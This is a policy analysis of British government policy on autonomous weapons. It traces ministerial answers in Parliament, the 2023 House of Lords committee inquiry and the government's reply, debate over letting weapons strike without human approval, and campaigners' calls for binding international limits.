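Ministers have kept closely to the policy in Parliament, sometimes repeating it word for word. In an early answer to the Lords, reproduced on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, the government described its position on fully autonomous weapons as "clear and unchanged". In the same answer, it gave an assurance about what it will do "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The word "fully" is therefore important, because ministers promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons but expect to use autonomous ones.

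Three months after the policy came out, a peer asked how officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that officials were still exploring how to deliver the policy and would elaborate on what human involvement meant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In the meantime, she pointed to the weapon reviews, whose findings feed into the instructions for using each system. More detailed internal rules, JSP 936, followed in November 2024.

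In 2023 the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers asked Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* reports that, instead of agreeing, he repeated the rule on context-appropriate involvement and the pledge. His answer was accurate, because agreeing would have committed him to a stricter policy than the government had.

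The Labour government inherited the wording in 2024, but ministers did not always use it. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, cited compliance with humanitarian law. He did not mention human involvement in the exchange, as reproduced by Westminster Brief.

Pollard returned to the phrase in February 2026 and applied it more widely. Asked about AI in the targeting cycle, he said that any system that supports targeting needs context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). That would include software that only recommends targets, whereas the 2022 rule covers weapons that identify, select and attack. He added that AI does not reduce the need for "robust human judgement", but did not specify whether someone must exercise that judgement on each target.

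In March an MP asked whether the forces could legally require AI companies to run fully autonomous lethal operations. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) records Pollard's reply in April that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. This is firmer than having "no intention" of doing so, and it covers use as well as development. But the test is the same, so the policy still allows a weapon that officials judge to have appropriate involvement. Barrientos's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that in May Al Carns, the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might allow for removing people from targeting decisions.

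Thomas (2026), in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*, described July's change of prime minister and defence secretary as continuing "governmental chaos". Andy Burnham's government has nonetheless pressed on with military AI. In August it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where Britain can train its systems on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, support responsible development but want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses the technology.

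There is no sign that the new government has rewritten the policy, and little evidence that it has reaffirmed it. On 20 October a Conservative MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran's reply for the Foreign Office, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), refers to "safe, legal and ethical" development and to talks at the UN and NATO, but does not mention human involvement. The omission may not mean much, since the question was about diplomacy and went to a different department. If ministers do want to change the wording, they could do so in the new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, which their predecessors promised in the investment plan.

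## The House of Lords committee's call for caution and the government's answer

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining this policy and concluded that the government had not lived up to its slogan, "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee wanted the government to define autonomous weapons, keep people in control of them, seek a ban on AI in nuclear command and lead efforts to reach an international agreement. It did not want the government to give up autonomous weapons. The government accepted much of the committee's language about control, but refused to adopt a definition, pursue the nuclear ban or support a swift agreement.

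### The inquiry

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the inquiry, and Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who belongs to no party, chaired it. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It also visited Northwood, the headquarters for Britain's overseas military operations.

Drone Wars UK, which submitted evidence, thought the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment and were never likely to oppose new weapons. They included Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces. Their background makes their criticism of the ministry harder to dismiss than a campaigner's, although it may also have made them readier to accept its assurances.

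The witnesses disagreed. Lawyers and software engineers told the committee that AI cannot currently judge whether an attack is proportionate and probably never will, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. In another session, according to UK Parliament's transcript, a speaker argued that autonomous weapons would be permissible as long as people kept relevant control somewhere in the system. The speaker would rule out a weapon run by a superintelligent machine because nobody could understand what it was doing.

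Houghton later complained that some witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and that others seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one. But he admitted that the experts disagreed so much about the risks that members kept feeling they had missed some crucial fact.

Supporters of autonomous weapons told the inquiry that these weapons could be faster and more accurate than existing ones, reduce casualties and spare troops dangerous work. The committee accepted that they might, but found the net effect hard to determine, and the ministry agreed. The committee therefore wanted the government to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated ones, including the mistakes made with each. The comparison is fair because soldiers also misidentify targets, but ministers cannot claim that the software is safer until it has been done.

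### Human control at every stage

The committee built on the government's standard of context-appropriate human involvement. Members acknowledged that control is hard to define, and that the right minimum depends on how complex and transparent a system is, how well its operators are trained, and where, when and for how long they use it. In their summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), they still told the ministry to work out what control is sufficient for each system, from design to deployment. They thought this mattered most when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

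The committee insisted on human control both to ensure compliance with the law and to preserve "human moral agency", meaning that a person should make the moral choice to use force. It did not ask for a person to approve every strike, and it set no minimum level of control itself.

The government replied on 21 February 2024, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It said it was already committed to meaningful human control. It would ensure this through context-appropriate human involvement before, during and after a weapon's use, including testing, monitoring and later investigations. It also agreed that operators need proper training, and was considering a licence that they would have to renew.

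The government said it accepted this recommendation, but its answer did little to meet it. The committee had asked it to demonstrate that its weapons would be under enough control to comply with humanitarian law, and to show Parliament that it could review weapons whose software keeps learning, with a threshold for when a new review is due. The ministry listed its procedures instead. It said that another review would be appropriate after "material changes", without defining "material", and gave no example of a completed review.

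The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, went further when peers debated the report on 19 April. According to Hansard, he promised that the ministry would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". He treated control as a consequence of having the policy, whereas the committee had treated it as something the government must establish for each weapon.

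### The dispute over a definition

In 2023, the committee was surprised to find that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon system. Another Lords committee had criticised the old, futuristic definition in 2018 and warned of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

Lisvane's committee proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" with no further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous system has some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging a target. Under these definitions, a one-way drone that searches for tanks and attacks them is fully autonomous, while a Project NYX drone that recognises a tank but waits for permission to fire would be partially autonomous.

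The case for a definition is that officials need to know which weapons a rule covers to apply it consistently, and Parliament needs to know to check whether they have. Browne compared the government's approach to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and whose existence is only a rumour. Ministers appeared to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous", but he objected that it relied on undefined words such as "goals" and "parameters". He also cited evidence from Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology, that loose terms allow unscrupulous states to develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. The committee knew that technology would change, but thought even a provisional definition would be useful.

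The government refused to adopt a definition. The Ministry of Defence had told the inquiry that a narrow one could quickly become outdated. In its reply, it made a more political argument, that people who want a ban tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for one, and that a ban would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. Minto added in the debate that states which ignore the law could use a definition to constrain those that obey it.

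The ministry's best argument is that the committee's definition classifies a weapon by what it can do, whatever limits people put on its use. The ministry feared that a ban based on such a definition would cover, for example, a drone with software that could choose and attack targets alone, even if its operators had locked that mode and approved every strike. A government that wants to judge each weapon by its circumstances has good reason to object.

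But capability also matters because, as Enemark warned, an operator may be able to hand over the attack by flicking a switch, so the lock protects people only until someone removes it. The committee also wanted to prohibit only weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, a much smaller group than its definition covers. The ministry accepted that the committee was not seeking a ban on the whole category, but feared what others would do with the wording.

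American experience suggests that this fear is exaggerated. The United States has used a broad definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, and it still helped to block binding rules in November 2026. Britain had also partly defined them in 2022, when it applied its policy to weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

A definition, however, could have threatened ministers' simplest pledge, that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. Clement-Jones pointed out that the lack of a definition allows them to make it. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member of the committee, reminded peers that the Navy's Phalanx gun can find targets and open fire automatically. Phalanx might well count as fully autonomous under the committee's wording, although it is debatable whether shooting down a missile is "lethal force". If it did count, ministers would have had to drop the pledge or add an exception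 for missile defence. That exception would be easy to defend and would make the pledge more informative to the public.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications are the people, sensors and links through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and passes on the order. Lisvane told the Lords that AI could improve early warning, protect the system from hackers and help analysts compare intelligence from different sources.

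The committee was more worried about the dangers. AI could leave leaders with less time to decide, which makes misunderstandings more likely. An enemy could hack the software or tamper with its training data, and officials could mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. One witness, whose evidence Parliament published, said that AI in nuclear weapons raises the same problems as other military uses of AI, such as poisoned data and unpredictable behaviour, but that the consequences could be existential. The committee wanted Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in this area.

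The government did not agree to seek a prohibition. It repeated its commitment to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. Under this commitment, a person must decide whether to launch, but software may supply the warning that person acts on. If the software wrongly reports incoming missiles, the person must decide based on false information, with perhaps only minutes to check it.

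The Earl of Erroll recalled a false alarm in which faulty sensors indicated an attack on the United States, until someone noticed that the picture did not look right. He said an AI system might have spotted the error sooner, or it might have done the opposite. Lord Stevens mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

A complete ban would be difficult to design because it would also cover uses that make accidents less likely, such as better protection against hackers. It would be even harder to verify, since no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command software. Still, the government's promise does not address the committee's main concerns, bad information and lack of time. The government did not offer a narrower ban on software that recommends or orders a launch, which might have been a reasonable compromise.

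### An international agreement

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Its summary mentions both a binding treaty and non-binding measures that clarify existing law, and it cared more about reaching an agreement quickly than about which form it took. It wanted states to settle what a weapon must do to comply with humanitarian law, and to prohibit any that fail. Drone Wars UK read the committee's call as unequivocal support for a treaty, although the committee had left the form open.

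Members were also surprised that the government wanted to keep the discussion in the UN expert group in Geneva, which had produced no substantive results in the previous 12 months. The government replied that the group was still the best forum and that humanitarian law was enough. In the debate, Minto said that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries" because states that ignore the law could use the agreement to constrain law-abiding states. This was also the reason given for refusing a definition.

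This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans useful weapons, because Britain would give them up and Russia might not. It is much weaker against the committee's proposal to ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The government says British forces may not use a weapon in breach of that law, so the ban would restrict them little, though it would be harder to agree which weapons cannot comply.

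Some committee members doubted the recommendation. Hamilton, who had signed the report, told the Lords he was "absolutely certain" that nothing would happen. Stevens preferred to build on a voluntary 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, the United States and France, but Russia and China had not, so voluntary rules also risk constraining only the states that choose to follow them.

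### Testing, buying and hiring

The committee accepted that it may be impossible to test a weapon against everything it could meet in battle. It therefore wanted the ministry to develop standards for how reliable and predictable a system must be before anyone uses it. The committee was particularly concerned about data, because real battlefield data is scarce and often poor, and a supplier may not let the ministry inspect the data or methods behind its model.

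The Ministry of Defence agreed that testing must be rigorous, and that a system may need new tests when its surroundings change. It said it would look at contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose how they trained their models. But it called its existing processes robust and promised only to review them and update them if necessary. Lisvane complained that the ministry gave no detail on how it would create the new standards.

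Members also warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", or planning as if only one's own side will have autonomous weapons. They thought Britain was doing too little to protect its systems from attack or to counter enemy systems. The ministry replied that significant work was under way.

The committee recommended that an independent group of experienced executives overhaul how the ministry buys AI. The ministry said it would examine options for outside expertise, possibly including an independent body. The committee also found that the ministry paid AI specialists about half what companies did. The government accepted that it might not be able to match company salaries, and hoped to attract specialists with interesting work, special allowances and exchanges with industry.

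Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, doubted that officials used to buying hardware from Lockheed Martin or BAE Systems could deal with Silicon Valley. He pointed out that Nvidia, the chip designer, appeared in only one footnote of the report and that the committee had overlooked Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. By May 2026 Anduril was on the government's shortlist of four for Project NYX. Mitchell had wanted a formal way to keep the report up to date and said the government had ignored the request.

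### Parliament, the public and the cost

The committee wanted Parliament to be at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons. It accepted that some information must stay secret, but said ministers must not use secrecy "to sidestep accountability". It also wanted ministers to seek the public's consent, and saw no sign that they were opening up the debate.

The government agreed that accountability was of "paramount importance", and pointed to the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry. It was less willing to consult the public, saying this was not widespread practice in defence. Lisvane thought the government had made no apparent effort to show how Parliament would hold it to account. The ministry did make one change quickly, publishing the minutes of its ethics panel's first six meetings by the time of the debate.

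The committee also asked for annual figures on defence spending on AI, without which nobody could tell whether Britain was spending enough. The ministry supported the aim but said AI spending was hard to separate from other spending, just as it would be hard to price the AI in a smartphone. Stevens agreed and expected it to become impossible to separate as AI spread. Minto nevertheless told peers that the ministry had spent more than £54m on AI research in the previous financial year and £115m over three years, and he put investment outside pure research at about £400m.

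In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the campaign group Drone Wars UK dismissed the government's whole reply as a public relations document and saw no intention to change course. That is too harsh, given the ethics panel's minutes and the ministry's admission that it would have to adapt its weapon reviews for AI. But the group was right that the government welcomed mainly the recommendations that matched its existing plans. For example, it had already begun work on the internal rules that became JSP 936.

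### The debate of 19 April 2024

Sixteen peers debated the report on a Friday afternoon. The motion was only to "take note" of it, so the House did not vote on the recommendations. Lisvane gave the government "two cheers" for its reply, while Mitchell called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

Several speakers were more worried about excessive caution. Houghton, who had helped write the report *Proceed with Caution*, asked the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress. What military professionals had told the committee led him to think that people would "nearly always" be the deciding factor in lethal force where law or ethics was at stake. Stevens wanted the Navy to "proceed with speed". He also argued that Parliament would be wrong to regulate AI as a separate class of weapon, because AI is a range of general-purpose technologies.

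Earl Attlee, a Conservative, gave a reason to keep people in control and then a reason to expect that armies would not do so. He imagined a drone finding an enemy armoured unit whose vehicles are parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, while the soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read that morale was collapsing would realise that the unit had given up and should not be attacked, but a drone might detect only a large group of tanks.

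Attlee then turned to Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones. He said that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets if jamming cut them off from their operators, unless a treaty prevented it. Clement-Jones thought Attlee had contradicted himself, but both parts of the speech can be true. An army may know that its drones will sometimes kill people who have given up, and use them anyway because it expects to lose without them.

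Other peers raised Gaza. Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative member of the committee, cited reports that Israeli forces spent 20 seconds considering each target identified by a system called Lavender. The Bishop of Newcastle quoted an intelligence officer who said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Neither of the committee's proposed definitions clearly covers software like this, which recommends targets but does not attack them. During the inquiry, the researcher Yasmin Afina had urged members to look beyond weapons to AI across the targeting cycle, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Hodgson said the committee had confined itself to lethal weapon systems because time was short.

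Baroness Anderson spoke for Labour, which won the general election less than three months later. She thought the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to talk to allies and industry, and suggested an agreed framework if the government could not accept a definition. She also asked how ministers would keep people accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". Minto gave her no specific answer but promised to publish rules on governance and accountability within the year.

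### What has become of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Reply in February 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a working definition | Refused | No public sign of a British definition |
| Ensure human control at every stage | Accepted, mostly in words | JSP 936 issued, but the policy still sets no minimum |
| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command | Refused, with a promise of human political control | Absent from a ministerial answer on military AI in October |
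| Agree an international instrument quickly | Refused | States have promised to "elaborate" one, with its legal status open |
| Develop testing standards | Accepted in part | Cole and Wilkinson are still calling for mandatory testing |
| Overhaul procurement | Accepted in part | Labour has created a National Armaments Director |
| Publish annual spending on AI | Accepted in principle | The Defence Investment Plan gives totals for "AI and autonomy" |
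| Involve Parliament and the public | Accepted, mostly in words | The committee has no current inquiries |

The ministry published the rules Minto had promised, JSP 936, in November 2024 under a Labour government, after telling the committee to expect them early that year. Anderson had also promised the Lords a national armaments director to reform procurement, and that official's group now helps lead the Digital Targeting Web. This reorganisation is large, but it differs from the independent overhaul the committee proposed.

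On the definition, Labour seems to have kept the Conservative position that Anderson criticised. The definition of "fully autonomous" that Britain gave the UN does not identify the wider class of weapons that the policy covers.

On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, the kind of wording the government had wanted to avoid. The lawyer Aurel Sari analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, without intervention by a human operator. This is close to the committee's definition of "fully" autonomous, which also depends on capability. Because the group works by consensus, Britain could have blocked the description. Britain does not have to use the same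 words at home, but it is now harder to argue that no workable definition is available.

Sari's analysis also partly supports the government's earlier concern. Earlier drafts referred to components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text requires only that they operate together. He argues that in a network of sensors, deciders and weapons, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed data to one. The sensor might then also need a legal review. He does not mention the Digital Targeting Web, but the government describes that network in almost the same terms.

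Ministers have shown little interest in the committee's call for them to lead on an agreement. In her October 2026 answer on regulating military AI, published by UK Parliament, Uma Kumaran mentioned "practical risk-reduction measures" and an international process on responsible military AI, but not a treaty or nuclear weapons.

Lisvane expected the Lords to return to the subject before long. However, they had appointed his committee as a special inquiry for 2023, and the *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page lists no current inquiries. According to UK Parliament, a later parliamentary inquiry into defence AI avoided duplicating the committee's work and focused on Britain's ability to develop and use the technology. The Lords' report, which that inquiry called comprehensive, predates both the Strategic Defence Review and the Defence Investment Plan.

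## The case for letting some weapons strike without human approval

In the 2024 Lords debate, Earl Attlee predicted that a country fighting for survival would let its drones choose their own targets. In May 2026 a defence minister said Britain needed to be able to do something similar. Strike approval is a person's decision to permit a particular attack. Those who share this view want commanders to be free to attack without it when waiting could lose the fight.

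### What Al Carns said

Al Carns, a former Royal Marine and then armed forces minister, attended a drone industry summit in Riga, Latvia, on 27 May. Interviewed afterwards for the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, he said he always tells people there must be a human in the loop. But he added that the forces must be able to remove that person "when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care whether they had one.

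Carns attached few conditions. The only one in his quoted words is "when required", and he did not specify who would decide that. The phrase "exceptional circumstances", which other outlets repeated, is the newspaper's paraphrase. He insisted that his view fitted current policy and that Britain would stick to its "strict rules and regulations". He also pointed out that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them".

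Carns may well have been right about the policy, because limits set before launch can satisfy it even if nobody is in the loop when the weapon strikes. On that reading, he described the existing rule more bluntly than his colleagues do. But the Financial Times also reports that some unnamed officials want human involvement itself to be optional. That would change the policy and contradict Pollard, who had "explicitly" ruled out weapons without human involvement five weeks earlier, in the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

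Britain's 2022 policy does not require that humans always choose the targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes British officials as considering whether to lift such requirements. International lawyers told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans taking people out of targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

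Carns could not change the policy alone. His written answer from April, *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), lists him as a parliamentary under-secretary, the most junior rank of minister. He and the defence secretary, John Healey, left the government on 11 June, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Ministerial appointment* (2026). According to Xinhua's *British armed forces minister resigns over defence spending dispute*, Carns resigned because he thought the coming Defence Investment Plan was "neither transformative enough nor sufficiently funded", so his departure was not a rebuke for the interview.

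The ministry does not appear to have replied to him directly. The nearest thing to a clarification came on 10 June, when the head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, said in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026) that British policy "remains" that humans are accountable for decisions about lethal force. He added that the forces would not compromise on responsible use. Accountability is a looser standard than approval, because a commander can be accountable for everything a drone hits without having approved any of the targets. Knighton also promised context-appropriate human involvement in the "development" of AI systems and did not mention their use, though this may only be loose wording.

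### What the February 2026 review covers

The Financial Times follows Carns's remarks by reporting that the government launched a review in February of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems. The review's documents suggest something more mundane than a rewrite of the rule on human involvement, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that officials were already rewriting it.

The Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), begins with the prime minister's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation for businesses by 25%. The ministry wants rules that are "as permissive and simple as possible", so that companies can deliver new equipment faster. It asked for evidence by 13 March.

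The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) mainly concerns "safety-related and operational regulations" for developing, testing, manufacturing, integrating and deploying these systems. It excludes procurement, which other reviews cover. The ministry asks companies where regulation has required unreasonable time or money, what stops them testing or deploying equipment, and what it should change. It does not ask about targeting, lethal force or human involvement.

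Ministers have described the review in the same way. In July Pollard told James Cartlidge, by then the shadow defence secretary, that the aim was to "ease the burden on industry and drive innovation", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. Pollard also mentioned a bill that would allow "sandboxes", in which developers can test equipment under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. The industry's usual complaint is that airspace and safety approvals were written for crewed vehicles.

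The review could still affect the rule on human involvement. The ministry invites evidence on "any other examples of process, policy or regulation that add time and/or cost", and a drone maker could argue that an approval step adds both. The political mood favours such complaints. In a Commons exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems*, the government said that "enough is enough when it comes to regulation". But a complaint alone would not change the policy, and there is no sign in the documents that the ministry set out to reconsider who approves a strike.

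### Adversaries who will not hold back

Carns argues that if two armies have similar drones and only one of them pauses for permission, the other will often shoot first. Knighton called warfare "quite literally a fight to the death" and said the side that adopts technology faster will win. He expects Britain's enemies to use AI in illegal and unethical ways without hesitation. The Strategic Defence Review similarly warns that Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", a line an MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In a lecture in December, a senior British military official said that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine.

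The public evidence about Russia is weaker than Carns's argument suggests. According to the Financial Times, Russia may be using Lancet drones to strike autonomously, but it is unclear how far people are involved. The newspaper's clearer example is the Ukrainian Saker Scout, made in Lviv, which uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. So Britain's friends are also under pressure to let weapons strike without human approval, which supports Carns's point about necessity more than his point about enemies' ethics.

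Britain's legal duties would stay the same even if Russia did everything Knighton fears. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. When Britain ratified the protocol, it reserved a narrow right of reprisal against an enemy that deliberately attacks civilians. It can use that right only to make the enemy stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. An enemy's use of autonomous weapons would not in itself break the law, since no treaty bans them.

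Carns could accept all of this, because he promised to keep the rules. He argues that Britain should not limit itself more than the law requires. His case depends on whether the weapons work better without strike approval, and an enemy's willingness to use them does not establish that they do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, warns that opponents can exploit a reliance on autonomy by poisoning training data, feeding sensors misleading inputs or jamming signals. It also warns that targeting software may give wrong results with high confidence in a place unlike the one it was trained for.

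An accident on 7 May, three weeks before the Riga summit, may be an example. Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that jamming had confused the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, enemy jamming caused a friendly country's autonomous weapons to strike a NATO member.

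Knighton, too, draws a different conclusion from the threat than Carns does. In his speech, he argued for controlling access to the best Western AI models and staying ahead in developing them. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece about a Russian drone whose AI reportedly picked its own target, uses the case to argue for international rules.

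### Seconds to stop an incoming attack

The argument from defensive speed is that a person may not have time to approve each shot. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a ship's crew that detects it 30 kilometres away has less than 20 seconds to respond. Slow drones cause the same problem when many attack at once. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 100 seconds to cover the last five kilometres, which may be long enough for someone to approve one shot, but if 50 arrive together, that person has two seconds for each.

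This is a convincing case against requiring human approval for every defensive shot, but hardly anyone in the British debate supports that requirement, and even Laura Nolan's campaign against killer robots does not.

The case for striking without human approval is much weaker for attacks on people or vehicles than for defence against missiles. An incoming missile can be identified by its speed and direction, has nobody inside and cannot surrender, and the defender cannot choose when it arrives. A force attacking lorries behind enemy lines usually has some choice about when to strike, and may be able to wait for a better look.

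Automatic air defences are widespread, but few countries have adopted the fixed guns, described by POST, that can aim and fire by themselves at approaching people or vehicles. Israel uses such guns for border defence, and South Korea has tried them out. Because the guns are rare, supporters cannot treat them as the next step in a practice that everyone already accepts. Their rarity does not prove that they are wrong, though, since few countries have borders like Israel's or South Korea's.

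The missiles Carns mentioned are a better precedent for his view than defensive weapons, because they are used to attack. But he did not name them, so the public cannot tell how much of the targeting their software does. Software does far less of the targeting when a missile picks out one tank in a column that a pilot has already identified than when a drone spends an hour looking for tanks.

The best way to stop a drone attack may be to kill the launch crews, who may be hiding in a village. A commander could call such a strike defensive, but the software would be selecting people on the ground as targets. Having only seconds to shoot down a drone does not justify skipping the checks on a strike against its crew.

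### Lives lost while waiting

The third argument is that waiting for human approval can put British soldiers at risk. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a radar may switch on only briefly. If the target disappears while an officer is still checking it, that target may kill British troops later that day. The number of targets in a war with Russia would make this worse. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, notes that a single Russian army, the 6th, has 170 drone crews. The head of the British Army wants one brigade to be able to defeat a force of that kind.

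If requiring human approval leads to more soldiers being killed, the requirement needs to protect something in return. Knighton illustrated the potential value of speed with the example of Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences just before the 2022 invasion. He thinks Russia might have found and destroyed them with the AI tools that the United States used against Iran in 2026. But his example is about finding targets quickly, and Russia could have gained most of that advantage even with a person approving each strike.

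Much of the delay may come from requiring senior approval. Tollast and colleagues describe how commanders, civil servants and even ministers grew used to overseeing individual strikes during the slower campaigns against terrorism. They expect that when there are hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level or junior commanders will have to approve most of them. Letting a captain near the front decide, instead of a board at headquarters, would remove much of the waiting and still leave the decision to a person, though it would not help if jamming cut a drone off from everyone.

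Faster strikes can also get soldiers killed. Some practitioners in the RUSI research asked whether automated targeting could put friendly forces at risk. An enemy can also broadcast false radio and radar signals so that its opponent wastes scarce missiles on decoys. A full assessment of the risk to soldiers has to include troops killed by their own side and troops left without ammunition, as well as those who die because a strike came too late.

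Soldiers make such mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, but his title is a reminder that human involvement does not guarantee the right decision. The case for requiring approval is that a person may notice something the software was not built to look for. Nobody has shown publicly how often that happens or how many lives are lost because of the delay. The Lords committee asked the government to compare autonomous and human-operated weapons, and such a comparison would do more to settle this argument than further anecdotes.

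### Practitioners who doubt the safeguards

Some people who work on targeting go further than Carns. Tollast and colleagues interviewed officials, service members, experts and people in industry for the RUSI paper, and a number of practitioners doubted that targeting needs such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards. They often argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the rules, so slowing British operations to follow them creates an unacceptable risk. Their views suggest that impatience with the rules extends beyond one outspoken minister, but the paper neither names these people nor counts them, so they may not represent the forces as a whole.

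Some safeguards, such as an extra signature from a distant headquarters, may be habits that the forces could drop. But they are legally required to check that the target is military and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, even if the enemy ignores the law.

The RUSI researchers find a milder version of this impatience in the official principles for the Digital Targeting Web, which include the line that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They argue that checks are extra steps and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. This is slightly too strong, because work done beforehand can save time later. Staff who have already listed the hospitals in an area, for example, can immediately rule out a strike on one. But someone still has to check whatever has changed since, such as whether a family has moved into an empty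 building.

Tollast and colleagues also question whether speed wins wars. By some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of their campaign in February 2026, more than one a minute. The strikes killed over 2,000 civilians, including more than 150 people, mainly children, at a school in Minab. The researchers do not think either this war or Israel's war in Gaza can yet count as a strategic victory.

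The strikes in Iran are imperfect evidence against autonomous weapons. People approved many of them, reports blamed human error for the strike on the school, and the Pentagon had cut the offices that worked on protecting civilians. The strikes are better evidence against the practitioners' case for fewer safeguards whether or not a machine makes the final choice. The researchers concede that there is little detailed public data on whether checks in recent wars were adequate. They suggest that armed forces review their own past strikes to find out which checks staff actually carried out.

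## The case for binding limits on autonomous weapons

Several campaign groups think Britain's existing rule on human involvement restricts almost nothing, and they want the country to accept legal limits that ministers could not loosen for a particular weapon. The ICRC, which is neutral in wars and promotes the law that governs them, wants similar limits. Carns and those who agree with him worry that a strict rule would hold British forces back.

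### The groups and their differences

In 2012 the British non-profit Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader demand for a legal duty to keep each attack under meaningful human control.

Article 36 and Drone Wars UK both belong to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but Drone Wars UK is more hostile to the technology. Its researcher Burt told the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* that no autonomous weapon could ever be "safe, reliable, and accountable", and that letting a machine take a human life could never be ethical. Taken literally, these objections would rule out every lethal autonomous weapon, but the treaty Burt proposes would ban only weapons that target people or that people cannot effectively control. It would regulate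 the rest, including automatic air defences. He also wants a British AI law with no military exemption and an independent regulator to enforce it.

The ICRC has never asked for a complete ban. Laurent Gisel, one of its senior lawyers, wants to prohibit specific categories and restrict others (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*). The organisation argues mainly from humanitarian law. Its main position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), leaves aside accountability and most of the ethics, whereas the campaigners put both near the centre of their case.

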